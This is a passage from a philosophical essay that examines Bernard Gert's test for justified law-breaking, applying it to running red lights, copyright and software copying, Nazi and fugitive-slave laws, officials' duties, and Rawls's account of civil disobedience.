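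Many countries deal with this problem by letting ambulances cross on red. Their crews are trained, dispatchers send them to calls, and a siren warns everyone else. These conditions exclude most of the mistaken drivers and make the remaining crossings safer.

### How narrowly can a breach be described?

A lawbreaker might try to pass the test by describing the breach so narrowly that almost nobody else's would match it. A driver could propose that everyone know they may run a red light at 3:12 on a Tuesday morning in a green Volvo. Gert's first step rules this out because the car's color doesn't help answer any of the ten questions, and the time matters only if it affects how likely a crash is.

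A cleverer driver will use the questions to describe her act as crossing on red when there is no chance of a crash, since the probability of harm is a relevant feature. By definition, such crossings never cause a crash, and they save time. If Gert accepts her description, every harmless breach of the law is justified, and his rule no longer restrains the careful lawbreakers whom Smith wanted to defend.

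Gert's reply is the one that brought the mistaken drivers into the hospital case. Nobody at a junction can tell which crossings have no chance of a crash. People can tell only which ones look safe, so those are the crossings they would make if they knew of the permission. A description can therefore be no narrower than people are able to apply when they have to decide. Gert doesn't put the limit in these words, but it follows fairly naturally from his view that even in a complicated situation it must be possible to describe what is morally relevant so that everyone can understand it.

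The limit still allows narrow exceptions. Suppose a traffic light in a flat desert is stuck on red, and the driver can see for a mile in every direction. Other people can recognize that situation, and few would misjudge it. The driver can then be willing for everyone to know that crossing is allowed in that situation. On this reading, careful people must accept a rule made for careless ones only when people can't recognize a difference between their cases.

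Skill is a harder case. A racing driver may be able to judge gaps in traffic that others can't, but if everyone knew that skilled drivers were allowed to cross on red, many unskilled drivers would think they qualified. Even if the racing driver is right about her own ability, she also needs something that others can check, like an ambulance crew's training and siren.

It is also unclear how exact the answers to the ten questions have to be. If a 5% chance of saving a life and a 6% chance are different answers, hardly any two breaches are of the same kind, and a permission "for everyone" usually covers only one person. According to Hallgarth, Gert thought other philosophers relied too much on the vague phrase "other things being equal" and wanted his list to replace it. But the test is still somewhat vague, because it is unclear when two answers count as the same.

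Gert has a partial answer, because by his definition the extra percentage point is a relevant feature only if it could change whether some impartial rational person would publicly allow the breach. But finding that out requires the comparison in the second step, so the first step can't be finished before the second begins. The test is still workable in practice, but people would have to try a description, estimate the consequences, and go back to add a feature if it turned out to make a difference.

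### Why imagine that everyone knows?

Someone who crosses on red at night, unseen, doesn't inform the public of anything. Gert acknowledges that the second step is usually a prediction about something that will not happen. The exception is a government considering a new policy, because everyone would know about it. An ordinary lawbreaker may wonder why a hypothetical situation should count against what they actually do.

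Gert imagines everyone knowing that they may break the law in the same way to find out whether the lawbreaker is being impartial. A tax evader can be happy to evade his own taxes but not want everyone to know that they may do the same. Looking only at the actual consequences of his evasion wouldn't reveal this partiality.

Hallgarth adds the more drastic case of forcing maximum-security prisoners to donate organs, which might seem to save more lives than it took. He thinks the idea fails once we imagine everyone knowing that it was allowed. His conclusion is plausible only because Gert's judges have to be impartial. A majority who never expected to go to prison might welcome the extra organs, but an impartial person must give the prisoners' terror the same weight as anyone else's.

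The requirement can rule out an act that does some good and almost no harm. Suppose a clerk illegally backdates a late form so that a poor family can keep its benefits. The family is better off, and it costs the public very little. But if everyone knew that clerks could do this whenever they felt sorry for someone, the deadline would soon mean little, and families with less sympathetic clerks would lose out. Some impartial rational persons, and perhaps all, would therefore refuse to allow it. Anyone who judges acts by their actual consequences will think that Gert has let an imaginary harm outweigh a real benefit. Gert has to reply that the clerk is claiming a power she wouldn't want other clerks to have, and that this is a real fault even if it never does any damage.

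Predictions about imaginary worlds are also hard to check. An optimist about human nature may expect people to use a permission sensibly, while a pessimist expects chaos, and Gert calls such beliefs unverifiable. If people disagreed like this about most breaches, nearly all of them would count as weakly justified and the test would settle few cases.

Evidence can sometimes reduce the disagreement. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping, for example, so people can check accident records to see how drivers use that permission. *Gert on Unresolvable Moral Debates* (2007), an article in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, goes further, arguing that considerations from outside the moral system can favor one side in controversies that Gert regards as intractable, such as abortion. Even so, a breach would remain weakly justified as long as informed, impartial and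 rational people still disagreed about it, since someone can lose an argument without being irrational.

### Kant and rule consequentialism

Kant's universal law rules out some harmless acts that Gert's test allows, such as making sure never to be the last to leave a party. Gert thinks Kant states the requirement of impartiality "far too strongly", since people need not favor *everyone* breaking a rule before they break it themselves. He finds the same mistake in R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who tried to combine Kant's idea with utilitarianism.

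Suppose a country forbids its citizens to emigrate, and a woman slips across the border. She can't want everybody to leave, because that would empty the country, but she can easily want everybody to know that they may leave, because most would stay. The two tests give different results in cases like this, where most people would not want to do what the lawbreaker does. They give much the same result where nearly everyone would use the permission, as with not paying taxes.

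A defender of Kant could reply that the woman's principle is really "Leave if you would rather live elsewhere", which everyone could follow without emptying the country. That reply may work in this case, but it makes the result of Kant's test depend on how people word their principles. Gert at least has a list of questions to guide the wording.

Rule consequentialism, which includes the rule utilitarianism that Smith discussed, is closer to Gert's view. Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, defends a version of it as the theory that best justifies our moral intuitions "from a single overarching principle". Gert distrusts such principles, and he compares consequences only when somebody wants to break one of the ten rules. A person who spends Sunday reading a novel breaks none of them and so has nothing to justify, even if spending the day another way would have done more good.

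Gert also criticizes utilitarians for overlooking relevant features such as what the affected person wants and how that person is related to the one who breaks the rule. This objection is weaker against rule consequentialists than he suggests. In his own procedure, such features help determine what kind of breach an act is, but the verdict then depends on what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of breach was allowed. A rule consequentialist can account for consent in the same way, by considering how much people would fear doctors who were allowed to operate on them against their will.

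The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong classified Gert's theory as "a sophisticated form of negative objective universal public rule consequentialism". The theory is "negative" because it is mainly about avoiding harm, and "public" because it evaluates what everyone would know to be allowed. Gert replied that "there may be no point in denying that I am some form ...".

Gert can accept the label and still disagree with most others who accept it about how much consequences can settle. In the worst version of the hospital case, with few fatal crashes, one person accepts 22 crashes a week to save ten lives and another does not. A consequentialist who believes in a single correct ranking of outcomes must say that one of them is wrong. Gert thinks it is possible that neither is mistaken, and that the choice will have to be made by law.

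## Disputed laws and the difference between secret and open disobedience

When the law picks one of several answers that impartial rational people could accept, people who preferred another answer have to live under that law. Gert explained what they may do about it on AskPhilosophers.org, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. In January 2006, a reader asked whether it was wrong to share copyrighted songs and videos online, and suggested that the law should stop protecting copyright. Gert and the British philosopher David Papineau both replied (Gert and Papineau 2006). Gert discussed whether people may break such a law, while Papineau discussed whether copyright law is justified.

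### Song sharing and underage drinking

Gert says that if sharing the songs is illegal, it is morally wrong, because a person can rationally regard copyright law as justified. He holds that it is immoral, "except in special circumstances", to violate a law that some impartial rational persons take to be justified. He says the same about the American ban on drinking under the age of 21. Someone can rationally think the ban is justified, so people under 21 act immorally when they break it, even though many of them see nothing wrong with drinking.

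A law can be called disputed if some impartial rational persons regard it as justified and others do not. Disputed laws are common. Gert mentions rules on construction and pollution, which people judge differently because some care more about freedom and others more about welfare. A law is indefensible if no impartial rational person could regard it as justified, and Gert's reason for obeying copyright law doesn't apply to such a law.

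Gert doesn't expect opponents of a disputed law to change their minds. He thinks a person can rationally believe both that copyright law is justified and that it should be changed, so by "justified" he can't mean "the best law available". Someone may think copyright lasts far too long and still accept it as a law a reasonable legislature could pass.

People who think a law is bad may campaign against it. Gert suggests that they might even organize a very large group to break it publicly and nonviolently, which "might count as justified civil disobedience". But he calls secretly breaking a law because one disagrees with it "clearly immoral" and an example of arrogance.

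Gert doesn't explain what the special circumstances would be. One example might be a nurse who illegally sends a copyrighted training video to a clinic that urgently needs it to operate a ventilator. She would send it even if she supported copyright law, so her justification doesn't depend on disagreeing with the law.

### Disagreeing about a law and disagreeing about a breach

Gert says secret song sharing is clearly immoral, which seems to contradict his own test. Under that test, a breach is weakly justified when some impartial rational persons would publicly allow it and others would not. If such persons disagree about copyright law, secret song sharing would seem to be weakly justified.

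The contradiction disappears if people who disagree about the law can still agree about whether breaking it is justified. An opponent of copyright might secretly share songs because she disagrees with the law. To be impartial, she must be willing for everyone to know that people may secretly break any disputed law they disagree with. That permission would also cover a neighbor who disagrees with fishing quotas and a landlord who disagrees with the fire code.

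Suppose a country has ten million citizens and 200 disputed laws, and each citizen disagrees with 20 of them. If everyone knew they were allowed to secretly break the laws they disagreed with, a citizen could ignore her 20, but on average a million people could ignore each of the other 180, which she wants people to follow. She would reject that arrangement, as would supporters of copyright. So Gert can say that no impartial rational person would let everyone who disagrees with a controversial law break it in secret.

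People can also agree about a law and disagree about a breach of it, as the last row of the table shows.

| Breach | Is the law disputed? | Who would publicly allow the breach? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing on red to save a dying passenger, when such trips rarely cause a crash | No | Everyone | Strongly justified |
| Secretly sharing songs because one disagrees with copyright law | Yes | Nobody | Unjustified |
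| Openly breaking copyright law in a large group in order to change it | Yes | Perhaps some people | Weakly justified, if some would |
| Crossing on red in an emergency, when panicking drivers cause many minor crashes | No | Some people | Weakly justified |

An opponent of copyright law can obey it without pretending that it is a good law. Gert thinks people can look for a consensus on disputed questions without compromising their moral integrity, and presumably the same is true of obeying the law in the meantime.

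### Why openness matters

Publicly allowing a breach doesn't mean committing it in public, and none of Gert's ten questions concerns whether the lawbreaker acts openly. Openness can matter only if it changes the answer to one of those questions or the consequences of publicly allowing the breach.

Breaking a disputed law openly rather than secretly probably changes the consequences a great deal. People who break a law openly risk a fine or arrest, and few would accept that risk for a free album. So if everyone knew that people were allowed to break disputed laws openly in order to change them, most of those who did so would care about the law in question. If they knew that secret violations were allowed too, anyone who wanted free music would have a reason to decide that they object to copyright.

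Open protesters also want a change that would apply to everyone, while a secret sharer can leave the law as it is and rely on other people to keep paying the musicians.

Gert says only that impartial rational persons might allow the open breach. Some might refuse because they fear that well-organized groups would weaken laws that protect everyone else.

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson sets a stricter standard, according to Pecorino's summary in *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*. She thinks civil disobedience is justified only when obeying the law would be immoral, and nobody acts immorally by not copying a program. On this view, a mass public breach of copyright law would also be unjustified. Gert would allow such a protest even against a law that people could obey with a clear conscience. Neither would excuse someone who secretly copies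 programs at home.

A student who shares songs under his own name, with no interest in changing the law, falls between Gert's two cases because he is neither secretive nor protesting. The risk of punishment might discourage some people from imitating him. But if everyone knew they could ignore disputed laws as long as they did so openly, the laws that police rarely enforce would soon have little effect. His openness therefore doesn't seem to be enough to justify breaking the law.

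### Copying a program for a friend

Secret lawbreaking is easier to sympathize with when it helps somebody else. In *Should I Copy My Neighbor's Software?* (1995), Helen Nissenbaum defended some unauthorized copying of this kind. In her example, a person is struggling with a computer task, and a friend owns a program that would solve the problem. It seems unkind for the friend to refuse to make a copy, and Nissenbaum concludes that making one is sometimes morally acceptable.

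Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, goes further and wants to abolish intellectual property protection for software. *Is unauthorized copying of software theft?* quotes his view that signing a typical software license "means betraying your neighbors". Nissenbaum's argument is harder for Gert to answer, because a person can accept it without thinking that copyright should be abolished.

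In his 1999 article on computing, Gert replied that illegally copying a program to help a friend is clearly immoral. Relieving the friend's trouble would follow a moral ideal, and moral ideals can justify breaking a rule, so Gert can't dismiss that trouble as irrelevant. But he can ask whether the copier is being impartial. Anyone who approves of copying a stranger's program for a friend must also approve when a stranger copies a program that the friend wrote and earns a living from.

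Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, shows how the rest of the argument might go. James Moor, Gert's colleague at Dartmouth, based his account of justice on Gert's. He considers a case that favors the copier, in which a graduate student would benefit greatly from a word processor but can't afford it, so the manufacturer loses no sale if a friend copies it for her.

Moor thinks someone who judges the act only by its consequences might approve of it. A more cautious person might worry that the university could reject the dissertation if someone discovers it was written on illegal software. Moor's own objection applies even if nobody finds out. If one person may break the law to benefit a friend, so may everyone else. They may also copy other programs, and other laws then seem "equally open to violation" whenever breaking them helps someone. People are fallible, so Moor concludes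 that no rational, impartial person would take the risk.

The student's poverty isn't enough to justify the copying, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a company sells 100,000 copies of a program for $50 each, and that another 20,000 people who would never have bought it get copies from friends. They benefit and the company loses nothing. Now suppose everyone knows that people may copy the program for a friend who can't afford it, and a quarter of the paying customers persuade a friend that they can't afford it and get a free copy instead. The company loses $1.25 million of its $5 million revenue. People can easily convince themselves that they can't afford a program, much as a frightened driver can easily think he has an emergency.

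Even given these figures, some impartial people might allow the copying because they think free copies for 45,000 people are worth a quarter of one company's revenue. To make the answer as clear as Gert says it is, we need to follow Moor in moving from software to other laws. The copier's reason is that the copy helps a friend and does other people little harm. The same reason would cover a conductor who lets a friend ride without a ticket, or a mechanic who passes a friend's unsafe car when it probably won't crash. It is hard to imagine an impartial person who would allow all of these.

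*Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) concludes that Gert's argument survives several likely objections, then extends it to other common excuses for illegal copying.

People often say that copying does no harm. *Microsoft on Copyright* argues that a company is harmed only if it would have been better off without the copying, and that eliminating illegal copies of Windows wouldn't make every user buy a copy. This is a good reason to doubt that piracy costs Microsoft the full price of every illegal copy. But it doesn't refute Gert, because his ninth rule, "Obey the law," also covers breaches that harm no one.

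Weckert, in *Intellectual property rights and computer software*, doubts that unauthorized copying is obviously wrong, "except insofar as it is morally wrong to act illegally". That exception is enough for Gert's argument, because he counts "Obey the law" as a moral rule. Someone who agrees with Smith that we have no general obligation to obey the law will see much less wrong with copying.

Someone who copies software may also be breaking a promise. *May one ever violate the terms of a computer software license?* describes licenses that purchasers accept by opening the package. On Pecorino's account, the philosopher Richard Volkman argues that someone who agrees to a programmer's terms and then shares the program has broken a promise to the programmer. This may be right if the buyer read and accepted the terms, but opening a package is about as doubtful a promise as the implicit consent that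 some philosophers think people give by living under a government. The friend who receives the copy hasn't promised the programmer anything.

### Is Gert's description forced?

Gert's answer about song sharing depends on describing the act as secretly breaking a law one disagrees with. An opponent of copyright may reject that description. The lawbreaker's opinion of the law does not answer any of Gert's ten questions. She could say that she is sharing songs, which gives people pleasure and costs record companies a little money, and that she would be glad for everyone to know that people are allowed to do this.

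If she means it, she isn't making an exception for herself, and it seems wrong to call her arrogant. If other impartial rational persons agree with her, the breach is weakly justified. Drivers would misapply a permission to cross on red when there is no chance of a crash, but Gert can't raise the same objection to her permission, because anyone can tell a song from a tax return.

He could ask her why it matters that the law is about songs. If she answers that copyright law does more harm than good, her reason applies equally to every other law that does more harm than good. But people can act only on what they believe, so they would break every law they *believed* did more harm than good. This is Gert's description again, or very close to it.

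The reply works well against the people Gert was writing about, who share songs *because* they disagree with the law. It works less well against someone who has no general view about bad laws and just thinks people should be free to share music. She would allow people to share songs but not to evade taxes, so by Gert's own definition the difference is morally relevant. She therefore doesn't have to accept Gert's description of what she does, and "clearly immoral" seems too strong for it.

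Gert could still object that her disobedience undermines the law as a way to settle disagreements. If drivers who wanted a speed limit of 130 kilometers an hour may drive at 130 after the legislature has chosen 100, the limit restrains only the people who already agreed with it. The same would be true of copyright if its opponents could ignore it. This is a good reason for most people to refuse her permission. But an impartial person might think that a settled rule matters less for music than for traffic, and could then give it.

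### Papineau's objection

Papineau replied to Gert three days later. His main objection is that copyright law may not be justified even by Gert's standard. He also remarks that it isn't always obvious which country's laws apply on the internet, so some people who share songs may not know whether they are breaking a law.

Papineau describes two views of intellectual property. On the first, creators have an absolute right to what they create, and the law merely protects that right. On the second, the law creates intellectual property to benefit the public as much as possible while giving creators enough incentive to create. Papineau says nearly all modern legal systems rely on the second view, because they protect patents and copyrights only for a limited time. He gives 20 years for patents and 70 years after publication or the creator's death for works of art.

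The law has to balance the interests of creators against those of the public. Papineau thinks the contest that sets this balance is unequal, because creators' representatives spend vastly more on it than consumers' representatives do. Internationally, the creators' countries also tend to have much more power. He therefore finds it hard to believe that any fully informed, impartial rational person would regard the present law as justified.

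If Papineau is right, copyright law is indefensible rather than disputed, and Gert's reason for condemning people who break it secretly no longer applies. They would still need a justification, because an indefensible law is still a law, but they would not be breaking a law that other impartial people accept.

An unequal contest is a good reason to suspect a law, but it doesn't show that nobody could accept the result. Lobbyists influence tax and farming laws too, and few people would conclude that all of those are indefensible. Papineau also agrees that creators should have some incentive, so he objects to where the law strikes the balance. Perhaps he has shown only that the law should be changed, a view Gert already accepts as rational.

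Copyright also has defenders. Volkman thinks programmers have a natural right to set terms for the use of their work, whatever the effect on innovation. But such a right may not support a law under which protection expires, so Volkman's argument supports ownership better than it supports the present law. Moor more clearly defends the present law. He thinks it seems just because the legislature properly enacted it and it doesn't unjustifiably violate anyone's fundamental rights, though he leaves open whether a better law would permit more copying.

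Copyright law counts as disputed, on Gert's account, if even one informed, impartial and rational person regards it as justified. Papineau therefore has to explain why neither Moor nor anyone like him is such a person. They are hardly irrational in Gert's sense, so Papineau would have to say they are partial or poorly informed.

He could say, for instance, that they don't know how much music people would still write if copyright were shorter. But the two sides can also disagree about how much information to require, since a
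high enough standard would disqualify all of a law's defenders and a very low one would let them defend almost any law. They can dispute impartiality in the same way, because a record executive has an obvious interest in strict copyright and a student with thousands of downloaded songs has an interest in weaker copyright.

Gert doesn't name a judge to decide who qualifies. Legislators can't settle the question by approving their own law again. A court can decide whether a copyright statute is valid, but not whether an impartial rational person could regard it as justified. Each citizen therefore has to decide whether a law is disputed or indefensible, and those who want to break it have a motive to call it indefensible.

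A cautious citizen could treat a law as disputed whenever well-informed people who gain nothing from it defend it, even if their arguments seem poor. Gert doesn't propose this rule, but it fits his worry about arrogance, and it would probably protect both copyright law and the drinking age. It would also protect some terrible laws. In the 1850s United States, educated people who owned no slaves defended the law that required the return of fugitives from slavery. They weren't impartial, because they didn't give the suffering of enslaved people the same weight as anyone else's, but many would have sincerely denied being biased.

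## Unjust laws and when disobeying them is justified

Gert's account of the scope of morality suggests how a citizen can recognize an indefensible law. He holds that all impartial people agree that morality protects every moral agent impartially, whatever they think about animals or embryos. If people can defend a law only by giving some agents' suffering less weight than others', no impartial person can defend it. This test is better than asking whether sincere, educated people defend the law, since the fugitive slave laws had such defenders. The slave states put enslaved people on trial for crimes and so held them responsible for their actions, which undercuts any claim by slaveholders that enslaved people were not moral agents.

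Some harsh laws pass this test. In *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, Greenawalt imagines a wartime city where a tenth of the residents are of Japanese origin and nobody doubts their loyalty. Enemy saboteurs who land at night can pass for these residents and have killed hundreds of soldiers. A night curfew on this tenth would stop the saboteurs as effectively as a citywide curfew. Greenawalt assumes the narrower curfew is unjust, but he expects many people to accept it. They can do so without discounting anyone's suffering, by arguing that a citywide curfew would take away more freedom without saving more lives. In Gert's terms, this curfew is probably disputed. The real measures of the Second World War, which Greenawalt thinks "smacked of virulent prejudice", are much harder to defend.

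Gert's own remarks on unjust laws are mostly general, like his point about majorities that vote away a minority's freedom. Hallgarth is more specific when he explains a passage in Gert's 1998 book. He thinks widespread lawbreaking is sure to do harm only if the laws being broken prevent enough harm, as the law against running red lights does. The slavery laws of the American South did not, so the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape from slavery, did no great harm however often its members broke those laws.

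Breaking an evil law still needs a justification under the ninth rule, but it usually has one. Whether people are also required to break it depends on what the law makes them do.

### Laws that command harm

Suppose a decree orders doctors to sterilize patients with hereditary illnesses. A doctor who obeys breaks the third rule, "Do not disable", and, if the patient has not agreed, the fourth, "Do not deprive of freedom". Refusing breaks the ninth, "Obey the law", so she needs a justification either way.

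If everyone knew that doctors were allowed to refuse such an order, patients would be safer and nobody would lose anything an impartial person cares about. But if everyone knew that doctors were allowed to sterilize people whenever a government decreed it, any government could disable whomever it liked. Her refusal is therefore strongly justified and her obedience would be unjustified, so morality requires her to disobey. She doesn't need a moral ideal to reach this verdict, because she is only declining to cause harm, not rescuing anyone.

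The first five rules also cover less direct contributions to harm, because Gert's wording prohibits acting in ways that cause the five harms or "significantly increase the probability" of causing them. Someone who reports a fugitive to police who will kill him therefore breaks the first rule, even though the police do the killing. It is less clear whether the railway clerk who schedules the trains to the camps breaks it, and harder still to blame the baker who sells the guards their bread. Impartial people can disagree about whether such acts increase the probability of harm "significantly".

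A law that commands action can also make it wrong to do nothing. People can keep the moral rules while asleep unless, as Hallgarth adds, sleeping means breaking a law or a promise or neglecting a duty. If a decree orders residents to report fugitives by Friday, someone who sleeps through Friday has broken it. The state can thus make every resident need a justification for staying out of the matter, though in this case one is easy to give.

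### Laws that forbid preventing harm

Other laws forbid people to shelter, feed or treat someone in danger. Obeying such a law breaks none of the first five rules, because failing to help is not the same as causing harm. In these cases the ninth rule conflicts only with moral ideals such as "Prevent death" and "Prevent the loss of freedom".

Following an ideal can justify breaking a trivial promise, and there is even less reason to obey an indefensible law than to keep such a promise. Every impartial rational person would normally allow people to break such a law to help someone facing death or slavery, so breaking it is strongly justified. But nobody is required to follow an ideal, so on Gert's account a woman who turns a fugitive away has not necessarily acted immorally, though she has done nothing morally good.

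Gert's tenth rule, "Do your duty," can require some people to help even when the law forbids it. A doctor may have a duty to treat a wounded fugitive, and parents have duties to their own children whatever the law says. Gert's note about people uniquely placed to prevent a serious harm without significant risk or sacrifice would also cover a farmer who only has to leave a barn unlocked. Gert's theory allows people without such a duty to refuse even very easy help, and Stratton-Lake's objection to treating rescue as optional seems stronger here than it did for ordinary kindness. Gert's view is much more plausible when helping could get the helper killed.

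The federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 contained both kinds of law. It penalized people who hid fugitives, and it commanded citizens to help catch them when an officer asked. Morality required a Bostonian to refuse to help catch fugitives, but hiding one went beyond what it required.

### Laws that burden people unfairly

Suppose a town charges members of a religious minority twice the usual fee for a market stall, though the extra sum is small. A trader who pays it harms only himself, and if he refuses, he breaks only the ninth rule. The surcharge takes some of his resources, so the ideal of preventing the loss of freedom gives him some reason to refuse, but a much weaker one than when a life is at stake. No one's life is at risk while he takes his case to a court or the town council, so Gert's question about morally better alternatives matters more.

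Heck (2005) similarly says on AskPhilosophers.org that it is at least permissible to disobey profoundly unjust laws, such as the Nazi laws about Jews, but that people might still have an obligation to follow less oppressive ones out of respect for the law, while trying to get them changed.

If the court and the council do nothing, whether the trader is justified in not paying depends on which permission he proposes. He can't want everyone to know that people may withhold any payment that treats them unfairly, since almost everyone believes some tax does. He can more easily accept everyone knowing that people may withhold a surcharge that names their religion, because few would misapply that permission. Openly refusing to pay the surcharge then seems at least weakly justified. Slipping past the collector is harder to defend, since the rest of the minority would still be paying.

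Greenawalt describes a milder case, in which a law school decides to remove overlaps between courses and tells a professor to drop a topic she considers essential. He supposes that this rule slightly infringes her academic freedom. He thinks she may still have a duty to follow it, because her refusal could encourage colleagues with weaker complaints and so defeat a reform that everyone agreed was necessary. Gert's test gives much the same reason to comply, even if nobody would in fact copy her.

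### The neighbor in the attic

Pogge (2009), also on AskPhilosophers.org, discusses a Nazi law that ordered people to report Jews to the authorities for internment. Suppose a German woman, Anna, hides a Jewish neighbor in her attic. When the police ask about him, she says she hasn't seen him for months.

Anna breaks the ninth rule by hiding her neighbor and not reporting him, and the sixth by deceiving the police. She prevents his internment and very probably his death, and he wants her to hide him. The police want the truth only so that they can seize him, and by misleading them she stops a much worse violation than her own. She has no morally better alternative, because no court will protect him and an open protest would lead the police to her attic. She deceives the officers intentionally but breaks the decree only knowingly, since she would be just as happy if it didn't exist.

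In the second step, Anna imagines everyone knowing that people are allowed to hide someone the state is hunting because of their ancestry, and to lie about it. This seems to cause a problem, because "everyone" includes the police, and her plan works only if they don't find out what she is doing.

Some invented figures show why the problem is not serious. A town has 1,000 houses, and 100 Jewish residents need shelter. The police can search 100 randomly chosen houses a month. If everyone knows that hiding people is not allowed, 20 residents find shelter in separate houses and informers betray the other 80. The police find about two of the 20, leaving 18 safe. If everyone knows that hiding people is allowed, all 100 find shelter in separate houses. The police find about ten, leaving 90 safe. The permission might lead the police to search harder, but they would have to search 820 houses that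 month to leave only 18 people safe.

The police learn from the permission that some people are hiding Jews, which they already suspected, but not which attic to search. Similarly, everyone can know that voters may keep their votes secret without knowing how anyone voted. An act can be secret even if a person would publicly allow acts of that kind.

Secrecy also has a different role here than in song sharing. Someone who secretly shares songs relies on others to keep paying the musicians, while Anna would be glad if everyone ignored the decree.

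Anna must still consider mistaken rescuers, like the mistaken drivers who cross on red. A man might hide his brother, who is wanted for murder, because he wrongly believes the police are persecuting his brother. But the decree itself identifies its victims by their ancestry, not by anything they have done. People can recognize such a case fairly easily, so allowing rescuers to break the law in these cases would protect few murderers. Every impartial rational person would allow what Anna does, so it is strongly justified.

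The verdict is less certain if the danger extends to people who haven't agreed to it. The police might kill Anna's children too. She has to count that risk in answering the second question, and impartial people could disagree about whether a parent may take it. Greenawalt makes a related point about a law against interracial friendships that officials enforce harshly against Black people and hardly at all against white people. A white person who presses a reluctant Black acquaintance to meet may wrong that person by putting them in danger, even though the law deserves no obedience.

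### When disobedience is required

Morality requires Anna not to report her neighbor, because reporting him would help to deprive him of his freedom and probably his life, which no impartial person would allow. It doesn't require her to take him in. Someone across the street who notices a face at the attic window and says nothing has also broken the decree, but has done everything the moral rules demand.

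In general, people must disobey a law when obeying it would break another moral rule without justification. When obeying the law breaks no other moral rule, they may disobey if they have a justification, but they don't have to.

According to McMaster University's notes on *Common Morality*, the harm an agent would suffer by keeping a moral rule is relevant to whether breaking it is justified. Suppose the police credibly threaten to shoot Anna unless she says where her neighbor is. Some impartial people might allow her to tell them. Others would object that if everyone knew that people may betray fugitives under threat, the police would threaten everybody. Because impartial people could disagree, her betrayal would be weakly justified, and staying silent would be heroic but not required. A threat to fine her would not justify the betrayal, because no impartial person would let people sacrifice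 a life to avoid a fine.

### What a job can't require

On Gert's view, no job can create a duty to do what every impartial rational person would find unacceptable, so an officer can't justify such an act by saying that he is only doing his job. This limit applies to legal work as well as to crimes such as driving a getaway car. Scientists at a cigarette company have no duty to make its product more addictive, and staff at an advertising agency have no duty to entice young people into smoking, even if the law permits both.

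The limit matters because a duty can help to justify breaking a moral rule, as it does for prison officers. If employers could create duties without limit, a government could justify persecution by hiring people to carry it out. Under Gert's limit, the officer at Anna's door has no duty to weigh against her neighbor's life. He has only the decree, which is not enough to justify his actions, just as a decree was not enough to justify the doctor's sterilizing her patients.

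Officials have duties under disputed laws, such as those that impose the death penalty. An executioner who refuses therefore has more to justify than a citizen who opposes executions. He may be able to avoid the conflict by resigning, which is often morally better than sabotage from within.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* suggests that officials who deliberately depart from their duties for reasons of conscience, such as jurors who acquit someone who is obviously guilty, may sometimes serve the aims of their office better than colleagues who follow every rule. Gert can go further in the case of jurors who acquit someone of hiding a fugitive from slavery. If every impartial person would find convicting her morally unacceptable, the jurors never had a duty to convict, so they are not departing from their duties by acquitting her.

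Gert thinks employees must sometimes do more than refuse to take part. Scientists at tobacco companies found that cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer, and he thinks they may have acted immorally by not reporting it. An independent researcher is not normally morally required to publish, but a company scientist whose employer is deceiving the public about her own subject becomes a party to the deception if she stays silent. She should first tell the company and let it correct its claims. If it persists, she has a duty to tell outsiders. A car salesman who believes his company's advertisements are false must not repeat them to customers, but he doesn't have to expose them.

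The same distinction applies inside a government. If a health ministry publishes false causes of death for prisoners in its camps, a ministry doctor who knows the real causes has a duty to say so, but a ministry porter does not. Under a dictatorship, the doctor might be killed for speaking out. That danger may justify her silence, but it wouldn't justify signing the false certificates if she could safely resign or leave the work to somebody else.

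### Must disobedience be open?

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which helps to convince the majority that they are sincere. Anna neither gives notice nor accepts the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses critics of Rawls who point out that advance notice lets the authorities stop a protest. These critics would count some secret acts as open if the people responsible acknowledge them soon afterward, but Anna can't acknowledge hers while the Nazis are in power.

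Rawls would call what Anna does conscientious refusal if she declined to obey a direct order and the authorities knew about it, and conscientious evasion if she did so covertly. His example of evasion is secretly breaking a fugitive slave law. He argues that refusal can be justified because the natural duty not to become the agent of grave injustice to another person can outweigh the duty to obey. This duty clearly supports Anna's silence, but it supports hiding her neighbor less directly, because people who merely turned the neighbor away would not be the state's agents.

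Rawls would still agree with Gert about Anna. His theory of civil disobedience covers only societies that are nearly just, and he sees no difficulty about nonviolent opposition to a corrupt system if any opposition to it is justified. The two accounts differ more over protest in a reasonable democracy, where Rawls sets three conditions:

1. The injustice is substantial and clear, preferably a violation of equal basic liberties or a blatant denial of equal opportunity.
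2. The protesters have already appealed to the majority in good faith and failed, unless the case is extreme.
3. If many groups have equally good grounds for disobedience, they coordinate so that together they don't damage a just constitution.

Rawls's third condition resembles Gert's test, because a group that claims the right to disobey must allow it to every group in the same position. But Rawls limits protest only when enough groups are likely to act, and he expects this to be rare. His first condition normally rules out civil disobedience against tax laws, because it is too hard to show others that such laws are unjust. He would presumably say the same about most of copyright law. Gert says that openly breaking copyright law in a large group might be justified, so he may allow a protest that Rawls would reject.

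Rawls and Gert can also differ about breaking a law to help someone. Greenawalt imagines a driver, Doris, who exceeds a 30-mile-an-hour limit to get a stranger with a painful broken arm to the hospital. He reads Rawls as letting the duty to comply with just institutions yield to another duty of justice, but not to people's welfare alone. Rawls might count helping the stranger as a duty of mutual aid, but that duty lapses if helping puts Doris at excessive risk. If she could lose her job because of the delay, she may no longer have a duty to help, and she would then lose her justification for speeding. Greenawalt finds this implausible. Gert's theory avoids it because relieving pain is a moral ideal whether or not anyone is required to do it, so Doris's justification doesn't depend on whether her job is at risk.

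On the other hand, Rawls sometimes requires refusal before anyone has given a wicked order. He thinks a citizen may have a duty to refuse military service if the war's aims are dubious enough and soldiers are likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust commands, partly because a soldier might not be able to resist those commands later. Gert's rules can also support refusing, since enlisting in such an army may significantly increase a person's chance of causing unjustified deaths. People can again disagree about how large the increase must be.

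### Judging one act or a public permission

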